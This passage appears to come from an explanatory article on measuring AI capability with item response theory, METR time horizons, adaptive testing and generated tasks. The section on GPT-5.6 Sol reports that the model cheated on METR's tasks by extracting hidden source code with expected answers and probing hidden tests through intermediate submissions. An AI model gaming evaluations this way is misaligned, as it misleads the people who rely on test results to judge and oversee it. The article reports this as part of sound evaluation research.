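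The scale fails most clearly at the top. Hofmann and colleagues point out that items which no calibration model solved all get effectively the same maximum difficulty. Some may be slightly too hard for those models and others close to impossible, but the data can't distinguish them. When a stronger model is tested, an adaptive test quickly moves to those items and has no basis for choosing among them. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend regularly updating the calibration with results from new models.

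Zhou and colleagues used the four-parameter formula with 12 models, so they estimated four numbers per item from at most 12 answers. They used a neural network that learns all the items and models together. It correctly predicted about 80% of held-out answers, compared with 72% for the best conventional fit. To test stability, they repeated the estimation on random subsets of the items, and the new estimates correlated with the originals at 0.74 to 0.95. But they kept the same 12 models throughout, so the test doesn't show whether other models would have produced the same difficulties.

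This affects their finding that item difficulties rarely exceeded 1.0 while the best models were above 3.0. When strong models fail an item, the four-parameter formula can fit the failures with either a high difficulty or a low ceiling, and twelve answers are seldom enough to tell which is right. Zhou and colleagues estimated low ceilings for two of the harder science benchmarks and attributed these to poorly written questions, but some of those questions may have been too hard for the models of the time.

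### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The same approach works with whole benchmarks in place of items. Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks into its Capabilities Index, and estimates the benchmarks' relative difficulty from models tested on more than one of them. If the same models score 80% on benchmark X and 20% on benchmark Y, Y is harder. Epoch can then compare an old model tested only on X with a new one tested only on Y, even if the new model would score nearly 100% on X. The index can therefore continue after individual benchmarks saturate.

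For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits a logistic curve that converts an index value into an expected score. A steep curve means that a small gain in general capability produces a large gain in score, so the benchmark will probably saturate quickly. A shallow curve separates models over a wider range of capability. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* lists GPT-5 mini, at its medium setting, at 141.96 on the index. It scored 78% on practice problems for a school mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath. GPT-5 nano, at its high setting, was at 138.81 and scored 8% on FrontierMath. The two models differed by about three points on the index and 11 percentage points on FrontierMath, but the same index gap would make almost no difference on a benchmark that both had nearly mastered.

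The index has the weaknesses of any single ability scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted both fields, where a computer can check the answers, and Epoch warns that the speed-up may not extend to other work. An index built mainly from programming and mathematics benchmarks would record the speed-up as an increase in general capability.

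The units matter when someone uses an index to measure the speed of progress. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR reported on Anthropic's internal data in November 2026. Using the company's own benchmark index, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. This estimate treats a point gained at the top of the index as equal to a point gained lower down. The statistical fit makes the points equal in their effect on expected scores, but they need not be equal in usefulness or danger. METR cautioned that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement.

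### METR's time horizon

METR measures a task's difficulty by the time a skilled person needs to complete it, a unit that people already understand. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks (2025)* introduced this measure, estimated OpenAI's o3 horizon at about 110 minutes, and found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

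METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and computer security to attempt each task as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that a few very slow attempts distort less. Where there are no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

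p = logistic(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to complete the task, h is the model's horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. This is the two-parameter formula with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty. METR fits h and β separately for each model but bases t on human completion times, so adding a new AI model doesn't change any task's difficulty.

A hypothetical model with a horizon of one hour and a β of 0.6 for each doubling of task length has a 35% chance of completing a two-hour task. Its chance reaches 80% only on tasks that take a person about 12 minutes or less. So a model with a one-hour horizon is far from reliable on one-hour tasks. The horizon also doesn't mean that the model works for an hour, since models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

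### GPT-5.6 Sol and the shortage of long tasks

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different answers. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its usual harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others it used its intermediate submissions to obtain information about hidden tests. The horizon depended on how METR scored these attempts:

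| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none reported |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. Each rule for scoring cheating attempts introduces a different bias. Counting an attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving it out removes some of the most informative tasks, because several long ones then have no data.

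A few doubtful results would have moved the estimate much less if there had been plenty of long tasks. But the tasks behind the original horizon mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current suite. Once a model solves nearly every task, its horizon depends on a handful of results from the longest ones, as with the imaginary model that solved all three items. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, but it based this on benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the general trend.

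METR has since widened its tests. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five separate tasks, including a competition to train a small language model on a limited budget and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. In November, it published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, says that the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than the originals. The scale can therefore be extended, but doing so is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that just timing people on 50 new 32-hour tasks would easily cost more than a million dollars.

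### Difficulty for people and difficulty for models

The time horizon is based on the assumption that tasks which take people longer are also harder for models. METR's results show that this is only partly true. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a task's difficulty for GPT-5 depended only on how long it takes people, GPT-5 would have had roughly even odds of success on each of these tasks.

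In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used item response theory to estimate how hard 228 tasks were for 26 AI systems, then fitted a flexible curve relating that difficulty to the time people need for each task. Between about 2 and 30 minutes the curve is nearly flat, so a 25-minute task is hardly more difficult for the systems than a 3-minute one. Outside that range, difficulty rises almost in proportion to the logarithm of human time, as METR assumes. A model's horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 with a much smaller gain in ability than it needs to go from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the past growth in time horizons may reflect this flat stretch. Fithian's method also predicted results on held-out data better than METR's.

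The time a task takes a person can be a poor guide to its difficulty. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems would take a person a thousand hours, but they are no harder than one-hour problems, so METR requires that a task can't be split into independent pieces. Horizons also depend on the kind of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and reports similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

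Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the benchmark figures greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. He relies on data from OpenAI and Google about how their staff use AI, which show much shorter tasks than extrapolations of METR's trend suggest. Part of his criticism concerns those extrapolations, which go beyond what METR measured. But METR also found that models do worse on messier tasks, and that they perform substantially worse when a judge assesses the whole result than when an automatic check scores it.

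The November update included tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The time a person needs to design a good evaluation doesn't measure how hard it is for a model to recognise one.

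## Choosing each next question from the model's earlier answers

Once every item has a difficulty rating, a tester doesn't need to give every model the whole test. An adaptive testing program asks harder questions when a model is doing well, much as an oral examiner does with a student. Licensing exams for nurses and doctors already work this way.

### The adaptive testing loop

The program repeats the same few steps:

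1. It starts from a provisional estimate of the model's ability, usually 0, the average of the calibration models.
2. Among the unused items, it finds the one with the most Fisher information at that estimate.
3. The model answers, and the program marks the answer right or wrong.
4. The program estimates the ability again from all the answers so far.
5. It checks a stopping rule, and returns to step 2 if the rule isn't met.

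Suppose a bank has an item at every tenth of a point of difficulty, all with a discrimination of 1.5. The most informative item is then always the unused one closest to the current estimate. The program also uses a prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An imaginary model gives five answers:

| Question | Difficulty | Answer | New estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | right | 0.5 | 0.82 |
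| 2 | 0.5 | right | 0.9 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.9 | wrong | 0.6 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.6 | right | 0.8 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.8 | wrong | 0.6 | 0.52 |

Each new answer changes the estimate less, because it is weighed alongside more earlier answers. Five items with difficulties spread evenly between −2 and 2 would have given a standard error of about 0.64 for the same model, because two of them would have been far too easy for it.

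The model got three of the five questions right, but the evaluator reports the ability estimate instead of this 60% score. In an adaptive test with well-matched items, weak and strong models both get roughly half of their questions right, so the percentage correct does little to tell them apart.

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of questions, which makes the amount of testing predictable but measures some models less precisely than others. A precision rule stops the test when the standard error falls below a chosen value. In the example, a limit of 0.3 would take at least 18 questions and a limit of 0.2 at least 43. An evaluator who only wants a ranking can also stop once the order of the models is clear.

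The loop recovers from a few unlucky answers but not from a consistent fault. If a model keeps losing points because it replies in the wrong format, the program gives it easier and easier questions, then reports a low ability estimate with a small standard error.

### Fluid Benchmarking

Hofmann and colleagues built the loop into a method called Fluid Benchmarking and tested it on models still in pretraining. Developers test a model many times during pretraining to see whether it is improving, so tests that take little compute are valuable. The model also changes so much that the items that measure it well early on, when it can barely predict a word, are useless by the end.

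The researchers took their 102 calibration models from a public leaderboard, leaving out fine-tuned near-copies and all relatives of the models they planned to test. They then tested six open models, with 2.8 to 65 billion weights, at 61 to 94 saved stages of training each. The six benchmarks covered school science, arithmetic, general knowledge, truthfulness and two kinds of common sense.

The validity test for Fluid Benchmarking used a model's result on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that tests the same ability. With 50 items per benchmark, the predicted rank was off by an average of 15.2 places when items were chosen at random and models were scored by the share they answered correctly. Fluid Benchmarking reduced the average error to 8.8 places.

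Their second measure was how much the score jumps about from one stage of training to the next. They added up all the rises and falls and divided the sum by the net change from start to finish, which gives about 1 for a curve that only rises. To find out which part of the method was responsible for which gain, they also tested a version that kept the ability scale but chose items at random:

| Method | Rank error, 50 items | Rank error, 500 items | Variation, 50 items | Variation, 500 items |
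|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, share correct | 15.2 | 9.1 | 19.1 | 10.2 |
| Random items, ability scale | 11.1 | 8.4 | 15.7 | 10.9 |
| Chosen items, ability scale | 8.8 | 8.3 | 6.5 | 4.9 |

Most of the gain in validity comes from the ability scale, which gives items different weights. Choosing the items also helps when there are only 50, but with 500 it reduces the rank error by just 0.1. Choosing the items cuts variation by more than half, while the ability scale alone reduces it only a little at 50 items and slightly increases it at 500.

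The averages for variation need some caution because a few extreme values can dominate them. The measure divides by the net change, so a model that barely improves on a benchmark gets a very large value. With 100 items per benchmark, variation fell from 49.7 to 6.3 on the general-knowledge test MMLU, but only from 3.8 to 2.0 on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible ending to a short description. Small net changes may also be why accuracy on the full benchmarks had a variation of 23.8, more than twice that of 500 random items from them.

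The method also avoids mislabelled questions. Hofmann and colleagues used other researchers' list of errors in MMLU to count them, and found an average of 0.75 in a random session of 100 questions and 0.01 in an adaptive one. Mislabelled questions tend to have low discrimination, so the program almost never picks them.

During the last 30% of one model's training, its accuracy on 500 random HellaSwag items levelled off, but its estimated ability on 500 chosen items kept rising. In another run, the researchers stopped each test once the standard error was smaller than the typical gap between neighbouring models on the leaderboard. That took about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway, so a fixed-length test would have been too long at some stages or too short at others.

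### ATLAS

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, applied the loop to finished models with a system called ATLAS. ATLAS uses the version of the logistic formula with a floor for lucky guesses. The researchers calibrated it on 3,467 to 4,680 models per benchmark, many of them probably variants of a few base models.

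ATLAS stops when the standard error falls to a set limit, but never before 30 questions or after 500. The table shows the results for a limit of 0.1. The error in the table is the average distance, in points of ability, between the short test's estimate and the estimate from the whole bank.

| Benchmark | Items in bank | Items used | Saving | Error | Error with 100 random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
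| HellaSwag | 5,600 | 41 | 99.3% | 0.157 | 0.240 |
| GSM8K | 1,306 | 70 | 94.6% | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| WinoGrande | 1,045 | 70 | 93.3% | 0.155 | 0.167 |
| TruthfulQA | 627 | 48 | 92.3% | 0.064 | 0.103 |
| ARC | 839 | 89 | 89.4% | 0.084 | 0.183 |

Li and colleagues say ATLAS needs up to 90% fewer questions, but their item counts imply reductions of 89% to 99%. In a fairer comparison, against 100 random questions, ATLAS does clearly better on three benchmarks. On GSM8K and WinoGrande, its main advantage is reaching a similar error with 30 fewer questions.

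The errors also show that the stopping rule can underestimate uncertainty. A standard error of 0.1 would imply an average error of about 0.08, but the average error on HellaSwag, GSM8K and WinoGrande was nearly twice that. The program calculates its standard error as if the item values were exact, although they are estimates. An evaluator who relies on a precision rule should therefore check it against a few full runs.

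When Li and colleagues scored models on the whole item bank, 23% of models on GSM8K and 31% on HellaSwag ranked more than ten places higher or lower by estimated ability than by ordinary accuracy. Because the comparison used the whole bank, adaptive testing did not cause these shifts. Ten places is a small move among thousands of models, but some individual differences are larger. Two models that both scored 83.3% on WinoGrande had estimated abilities of 1.2 and 0.6, because one did better on the harder items, which also discriminated better.

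The new ranking seems to be more than noise. When the researchers split each benchmark into random halves, rankings by ability correlated more strongly between the halves than rankings by accuracy did, although the improvement was small (on WinoGrande, the correlation rose from 0.943 to 0.981). The improvement was larger between a college and a high-school chemistry test, where the correlation rose from 0.439 to 0.904.

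### A medical test calibrated on students

*Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a bank of 2,815 multiple-choice questions from a Chinese national exam, with difficulties estimated from the answers of more than 40,000 medical students. The bank is not public, so models are less likely to have seen the questions in training. Using students' answers also means that a new developer doesn't need to find a hundred models for calibration. However, the method assumes that questions which are hard for students are hard for models, and the researchers checked the statistical assumptions only on the students' answers.

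Thirty-eight models were tested on both the full question bank and an adaptive version that stopped at a standard error of about 0.3. The adaptive test used 37 questions on average and took 8.4 minutes instead of nearly seven hours. Its estimates correlated with the full-bank estimates at 0.988.

Most of this saving comes from accepting a less precise estimate. In a simulation, a program that picked questions at random needed 89 of them to reach the chosen precision, and one that picked the most informative questions needed 58. Stopping early therefore saved more than 2,700 questions, and choosing well saved another 31. Choosing well cut the number of questions by about a third, far less than the 98% reduction relative to the full bank.

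The researchers also report that the adaptive test ranked all 38 models in exactly the same order as the full bank did. This is hard to believe, because the two sets of estimates typically differed by 0.15 and some neighbouring models were only 0.01 apart, so a single short test should have swapped at least a few of them.

### Ranking models on graded answers

Many tasks don't have answers that are simply right or wrong. A summary or a translation gets a score somewhere between 0 and 1, from a formula or from a language model acting as judge. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, extended the loop to such scores. They kept the logistic curve but let it give the expected score, μ, instead of the chance of a right answer. Around that value, actual scores scatter with variance

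*k* × μ(1 − μ)

where *k* measures how noisy the scoring is. With *k* = 1, the variance is the same as for right-or-wrong answers. The scatter is greatest for scores in the middle and shrinks towards 0 and 1. The most informative item is still one that matches the model's ability, so the rest of the loop stays the same.

They also stop the test when the ranking is settled. For each pair of neighbours in the ranking, the program calculates the probability that the leader really is better:

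P = Φ( (θ₁ − θ₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²) )

Φ turns the gap between two models, measured in standard errors, into the probability that the higher-rated one is better. If two models are estimated at 1.0 and 0.6, each with a standard error of 0.3, the probability is about 83%, and the program gives them more questions. If a third model is estimated at −1.0 with the same standard error, its place is already practically certain, so the program stops testing it. When a pair needs another question, the program favours the model that is cheaper to run. If the budget runs out before the pair's order is settled, it reports a tie.

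With about 20 questions per model, the rankings agreed with the full evaluation better than rankings from randomly selected questions did (0.75 against 0.62 on Kendall's τ, where 1 means the same order). The program was right about 99% of the pairs it ranked with confidence. But it called 51% of all pairs ties, about twice as many as the full evaluation did, so the 99% figure applies only to the easier half of the comparisons. The confidence level also applies to one pair at a time, and Balkır and colleagues calculate that with five equally good models, the chance of at least one false ordering is about 18%. Four of the five researchers work or have worked for Trismik, the company that hosts the method's code.

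### Safety benchmarks

On safety benchmarks, where the "right" answer is usually to refuse a harmful request, the adaptive method greatly reduces the number of questions needed in some cases and doesn't reduce it at all in others. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) applied Fluid Benchmarking to six safety benchmarks in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*. On AIR-Bench 2024, they ranked ten held-out models using six adaptively chosen items out of 5,694, and the average correlation with the full benchmark's ranking was 0.91, compared with 0.73 for six random items.

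With ten models, a correlation of 0.91 is weaker than it looks. Swapping first with second, third with fourth, and so on down the ranking would still leave a correlation of 0.94. Six items are enough to separate generally cautious models from generally compliant ones, but they can't show which categories of risk a model is unsafe in, because AIR-Bench covers 314 categories and six items touch at most six. A developer deciding on a release may care most about a single category that the short test didn't cover.

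On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, random items did as well as adaptively chosen ones. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test with 11,435 items, adaptively chosen items did better in very short tests but worse in longer ones. Random selection passed a correlation of 0.90 at about 556 items, while adaptive selection was still at 0.82 with 3,000. The researchers had SafetyBench results for only 29 models and held out ten of them, so they had to estimate two values for each item from 19 answers. The program then probably favored items whose discrimination had been overestimated by chance.

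Spagliardi and colleagues propose using the variation in discrimination across items as a quick check of whether adaptive selection is worthwhile. If a few items are much more informative than the rest, choosing them should help. The check works for several benchmarks but not all. On SimpleSafety, adaptive selection beat random selection even though discrimination is fairly uniform across items.

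Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instead aimed to estimate the full benchmark's score. For several of their eight benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen items were enough, which is 97% to 99% fewer than the full benchmark uses. They calibrated on far more models, which probably helped.

### Objections and replies

Madaan and colleagues wrote in 2024 of a "false promise" of item response theory for language models, because tests shortened with it gave noisier results than ordinary ones. Hofmann and colleagues confirm that this happens with fixed selections. In their experiment, one well-known set of 100 items per benchmark had a variation of 30.5, compared with 19.8 for 100 random items. They attribute the problem to giving every model the same selection, and report a variation of 6.1 for 100 adaptive items. This is good evidence about noise within a training run, but Madaan and colleagues had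 measured noise between runs that started from different random seeds, which Hofmann and colleagues don't test.

Another objection is that models no longer take the same test. Two models may share few questions, so comparing them depends entirely on the scale. If the calibration makes one model's questions look 0.3 points easier than they are, its ability will be estimated about 0.3 points too low. On a common test, the same error would affect both models and largely cancel out. A common test is also easier to explain to outsiders, who can look up which questions each model failed.

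A short fixed test made of informative items is one compromise. Spagliardi and colleagues achieved savings of 80% or more with such tests on most of their benchmarks, and recommend them where comparability and simplicity matter most. In the main experiment by Balkır and colleagues, which covered nine combinations of task and scoring method, fixed selection did best on four, the adaptive test on four, and random selection on one. When they calibrated on three model families and tested one model from each of three others, the fixed test ranked the new models in nearly reverse order on both TruthfulQA measures, with nothing to warn the evaluator, while the adaptive test ranked them mostly correctly. But with only three models, one swap changes the result drastically, and on one of the summary tasks the fixed test ranked them perfectly while the adaptive test did poorly.

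Reuse of the same questions is a more practical worry. A program that always picks the most informative question will pick some questions repeatedly, and in Fluid Benchmarking the first question is always the same. Developers could train on the questions used most often, or those questions could leak. ATLAS picks at random among the five most informative questions, and two models then share between 11% and 24% of their questions. Li and colleagues also report that the average question appears in fewer than 12% of tests, but a few questions could still appear in most tests. Keeping the question bank secret, as in the medical test, and replacing questions regularly both help more than random selection.

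Calibration requires many models to take the full test before any model can take the short one. Balkır and colleagues estimate that their method saves more work than calibration takes after about 70 model evaluations on a dataset. Their 2% figure for items used excludes calibration. Calibration takes almost no extra work where a public leaderboard already lists every model's answers. Spagliardi and colleagues advise running the full benchmark for a single evaluation, or when the benchmark has few items. That advice fits many tests of dangerous abilities, which often consist of a few dozen long tasks that only a few models have attempted.

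Calibration also becomes less accurate as new models are released. Li and colleagues calibrated ARC on models released before May 2024 and tested it on later ones. The average error rose by half, from 0.084 to 0.126, which is tolerable for a rough ranking. Leaving out one whole family of models raised the error only to 0.091, so newer models seem to be a bigger problem than unfamiliar designs.

### The ceiling of a fixed item bank

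The medical test's question bank was too easy for the strongest models. Its hardest question has a difficulty of 1.44, and most of the others lie within half a point of 0. OpenAI's o1, the best model in the study, had an estimated ability of 2.25 on the full bank. The adaptive program had no questions well matched to that ability, so o1 answered 90% of its adaptive questions correctly, the same share as on the full bank. The three models above 2.1 needed about 70 questions each to reach the required precision, compared with 23 for models near the middle of the scale. Stronger models released since then would presumably need many more.

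The difficulties in that bank are at least known, because enough students answered every question. A bank calibrated on models has the further problem that every item that none of those models solved has effectively the same maximum difficulty.

Suppose there are 40 such items, and the calibration assigns each a difficulty of 3 and a discrimination of 1.5. A new model solves ten. From those answers alone, the program would estimate its ability at about 2.3. But if the ten solved items really have a difficulty of 3.5 and the other 30 a difficulty of 6, the right estimate is about 4.3. And if the other 30 have wrong answer keys, the model has solved every sound item, and its ability could be anywhere above the top of the scale. The answers are the same in all three cases, and asking more questions from the same 40 wouldn't distinguish them.

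Before calibration, Li and colleagues discard items on which nearly all models give the same result, as do Spagliardi and colleagues, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues discard those on which all models do. This makes sense for comparing the models they have, but it also removes the questions that would be most useful for the next generation of models.

The regular recalibration that Hofmann and colleagues recommend works once several models have passed the old ceiling and been tested on all the hard items, because the differences between those models' answers then show which items are harder. It doesn't help the developer of the first model to pass the ceiling by a wide margin, because there are no comparable models whose answers could show which of the unsolved items are harder. To measure that model, the developer needs items above its level whose difficulty is known from something other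 than earlier models' answers.

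## Generating new questions at a chosen difficulty

When an item bank is too easy for a model, the evaluator can make harder items. The evaluator can use a procedural generator, a program that produces new items from adjustable settings, such as the size of a maze, and can check the answers. A language model can adjust these settings until the tested model reaches a chosen score, or it can write the questions itself after studying the tested model's answers. These methods differ in how well they control difficulty and in where the correct answers come from.

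### Programs with adjustable settings

*Agentick* (Berseth, 2026) presents 37 tasks on small grids, such as crossing a maze, opening coloured doors with matching keys or herding sheep into a pen. Each task has its own generator and four difficulty levels (easy, medium, hard and expert), each of which sets ranges for the task's settings. The evaluator supplies a seed, a number that fixes the generator's random choices, and the generator lays out a new puzzle within those ranges. Every agent gets the same 25 seeds for each task and level, or 3,700 puzzles in all.

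Berseth also provides programs for solving all 37 tasks. The programs have high success rates, even on tasks where random movements make a perfect result impossible. Without them, an unsolvable task could be mistaken for a hard one in the results.

The table shows the share of puzzles that each of four agents solved, averaged with equal weight for each of six task categories. The agent trained from scratch learned by trial and error, separately for each task and level, and is not a language model.

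| Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 49.4% | 33.2% | 22.3% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 44.5% | 25.9% | 11.0% | 9.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned | 64.7% | 46.7% | 36.9% | 30.3% |
| Agent trained from scratch | 60.6% | 27.7% | 16.0% | 10.4% |

Success rates fall at each step up in difficulty for all four agents, so on average the levels are in the right order, but they are not evenly spaced. On the logistic scale of item response theory, with a discrimination of 1, the average success rate falls by about 0.9 from easy to medium, 0.6 from medium to hard and only 0.3 from hard to expert. The agents' ranking also depends on the level, since the agent trained from scratch beats GPT-5 mini on easy puzzles but loses to it at the other three levels.

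The same difficulty label means different things in different tasks. At the hard level, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 96% to 100% of the puzzles in a task about discovering combinations of tools, but none of the puzzles in five of the reasoning tasks, including one about colouring a network so that no two neighbours match. An evaluator who wants to place these tasks on one scale therefore still has to measure their difficulty. All three models are cheaper versions, as Berseth did not have the budget to test their developers' flagship models.

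### When a smaller puzzle is harder

Settings can also interact. *Frontier Learning* (Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2026) uses procedural generators to train models, including one for Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The Sokoban generator has settings for grid size, number of boxes and maximum solution depth, which limits the number of moves in the shortest solution. The easiest of the seven test levels has one box on a 6×6 grid and a maximum depth of 12. The hardest has six boxes on a 10×10 grid and a maximum depth of 80.

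The order is less obvious between these extremes. Level 4 has two boxes on a 9×9 grid, and Level 5 has three boxes on an 8×8 grid, both with a depth limit of 45. Faro and colleagues point out that a smaller grid with more boxes can be harder than a larger one with fewer. One reason is the number of possible positions. Ignoring walls, two boxes can be placed on a 9×9 grid in 3,240 ways, and three boxes can be placed on an 8×8 grid in 41,664 ways. The boxes can also block each other, and a box in a corner is stuck because the player can't pull it out.

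Even the order of the seven levels comes from a rule of thumb based on the settings. For training, Faro and colleagues assume no order at all. Their program tries a combination of settings, lets the model attempt each problem eight times, and calculates for each problem

regret = (1 if any attempt succeeds, otherwise 0) − share of attempts that succeed

Regret is 0 if the model always fails or always succeeds, and it peaks at 0.875 when one attempt in eight succeeds. The program concentrates on settings with high average regret and changes one setting at a time to find new ones nearby. An evaluator could use the same kind of search to find settings where the model succeeds about half the time instead, since those are the most informative about its ability.

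### Skill, patience and output length

Suppose a model has a 99% chance of getting each move of a puzzle right, and one wrong move ruins the solution. It will solve about 89% of 12-move puzzles and 45% of 80-move puzzles, although no single move in the longer puzzles is harder. A lower score at a higher difficulty level may therefore mean only that the model had more chances to make a mistake, not that the level requires better planning.

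A model needs to be reliable over many steps to complete long jobs, but an evaluator who wants to know whether it can plan needs to separate that reliability from planning. Berseth's levels can't separate them because they generally change several settings together, such as grid size, the number of objects and the length of the task. Changing one setting at a time would help, as would starting the model halfway through a long puzzle. If it does much better from there, the total length explains part of its failure.

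A model may also fail a long puzzle simply because it reaches its output limit. Faro and colleagues allowed their Sokoban model 4,096 tokens per answer, including its reasoning (a token is a word or part of a word). Across the five training methods they compared, the average answer length ranged from 3,529 to 3,838 tokens. For the method that averaged 3,838, at least half the answers must have been within about 520 tokens of the limit. Many answers were probably cut off before the model had finished, and these got no credit even if the reasoning was correct up to that point. The method with the shortest answers also had the highest accuracy, 45.2%. Fewer cut-offs could explain this, but a model that is better at Sokoban may also need fewer words. Repeating the test with a higher limit would show how much of the failure is due to length.

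The harness can impose a similar limit. Both harnesses built into Agentick show a language model only the current state of the grid, with no record of its earlier moves. On a task that hides most of the map or requires the agent to repeat a sequence, a larger puzzle gives the model more to remember, but the harness gives it no way to keep notes. Some of the decline in performance from easy to expert may therefore come from the harness.

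### Tuning the settings to a target score

A generator with a dozen settings has far too many combinations to try them all, and most of them produce puzzles that are trivial or impossible. Dsouza, Vishwakarma and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Benchmark Design*, have a language model, which they call the designer, search for settings at which another model gets a chosen score. Their method works as follows:

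1. The evaluator describes the task, lists the settings with their permitted values, and chooses a target score, such as 50%.
2. The designer proposes a value for every setting. If any value is not permitted, the program asks again, and eventually substitutes one that is.
3. The generator makes a small set of problems with answers.
4. The tested model attempts the problems, and the program records how far its score is from the target.
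5. The program adds a summary of the settings and the score to the designer's next prompt, and the designer revises its proposal.

After ten rounds, the program keeps the settings that came closest to the target and generates a larger set of problems from them.

The researchers, most of whom work for the data company Snorkel AI, tried this on three tasks. In the arithmetic task, a model must find a series of operations that turns one number into another. The spatial task asks where pieces end up after they and their board have moved and turned. The designer can make the board between 5 and 100 squares wide and ask for up to 15 actions of each type. In the third task, based on the τ-bench benchmark, the model handles requests from airline customers. The researchers tested OpenAI's o4-mini, with targets of 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%.

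The table gives the average distance from the target on the larger set, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The last row is for a simple program that tries random settings and variations of the ones that worked.

| Designer | Arithmetic | Spatial | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0 ± 8.5 | 5.3 ± 12.8 | 13.2 ± 10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 11.8 ± 10.5 | 7.4 ± 5.5 | 7.7 ± 5.2 |
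| Grok 4 | 8.3 ± 4.3 | 5.0 ± 8.1 | 10.3 ± 12.4 |
| Random search with memory | 13.1 ± 11.6 | 8.4 ± 10.5 | 21.3 ± 10.6 |

Dsouza and colleagues describe their method as two to four times better than the alternatives. Compared with random search, it is that much better only on the airline task with Claude Opus 4.1 or Grok 4 as the designer. Each experiment ran only three times, so the intervals are wide, and they overlap in every column. The language model does better on all nine averages, which is encouraging, but the experiment doesn't establish how much better it is.

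The results also looked better during the search than afterwards. With GPT-5 as designer, the best of the ten rounds on the spatial task was on average 0.4 points from the target, but the larger set was 5.3 points away. The distance from the target grew in eight of the nine combinations of designer and task. Keeping the best of ten noisy results would tend to produce this pattern, because the best round is partly lucky.

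A miss of this size does little harm when the goal is to measure ability. If an evaluator aims for 50% and gets 37%, the items still provide about 93% of the maximum information, other things being equal. The miss matters more to someone who wants to advertise a benchmark as having a particular difficulty, but that person can report the measured score.

Feedback from real attempts seems essential. When GPT-5 had to choose the settings without seeing any results, it missed by an average of 28, 45 and 24 points on the three tasks, and did worse than random settings on the first two. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, found the same weakness when a model writes whole questions. They asked GPT-4o mini to write questions at difficulty levels from 1 to 10. On one type of question, the intended level had a correlation of only 0.021 with actual difficulty, measured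 by how often a group of models got the questions wrong. The correlation rose to 0.089 when the model rated the finished questions, and to 0.415 when it answered each question several times and the researchers used its rate of disagreement with the answer key as the difficulty rating.

If the tuning works perfectly, every model scores 50% on its own version of the test, so the evaluator has to report how hard the items were, as in any adaptive test. Here that means reporting the settings, but several settings may not combine into a single measure of difficulty, as the Sokoban levels show. The simplest solution is to give all the models the same generated set. Dsouza and colleagues also gave the sets tuned for o4-mini to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the scores were similar on the airline task.

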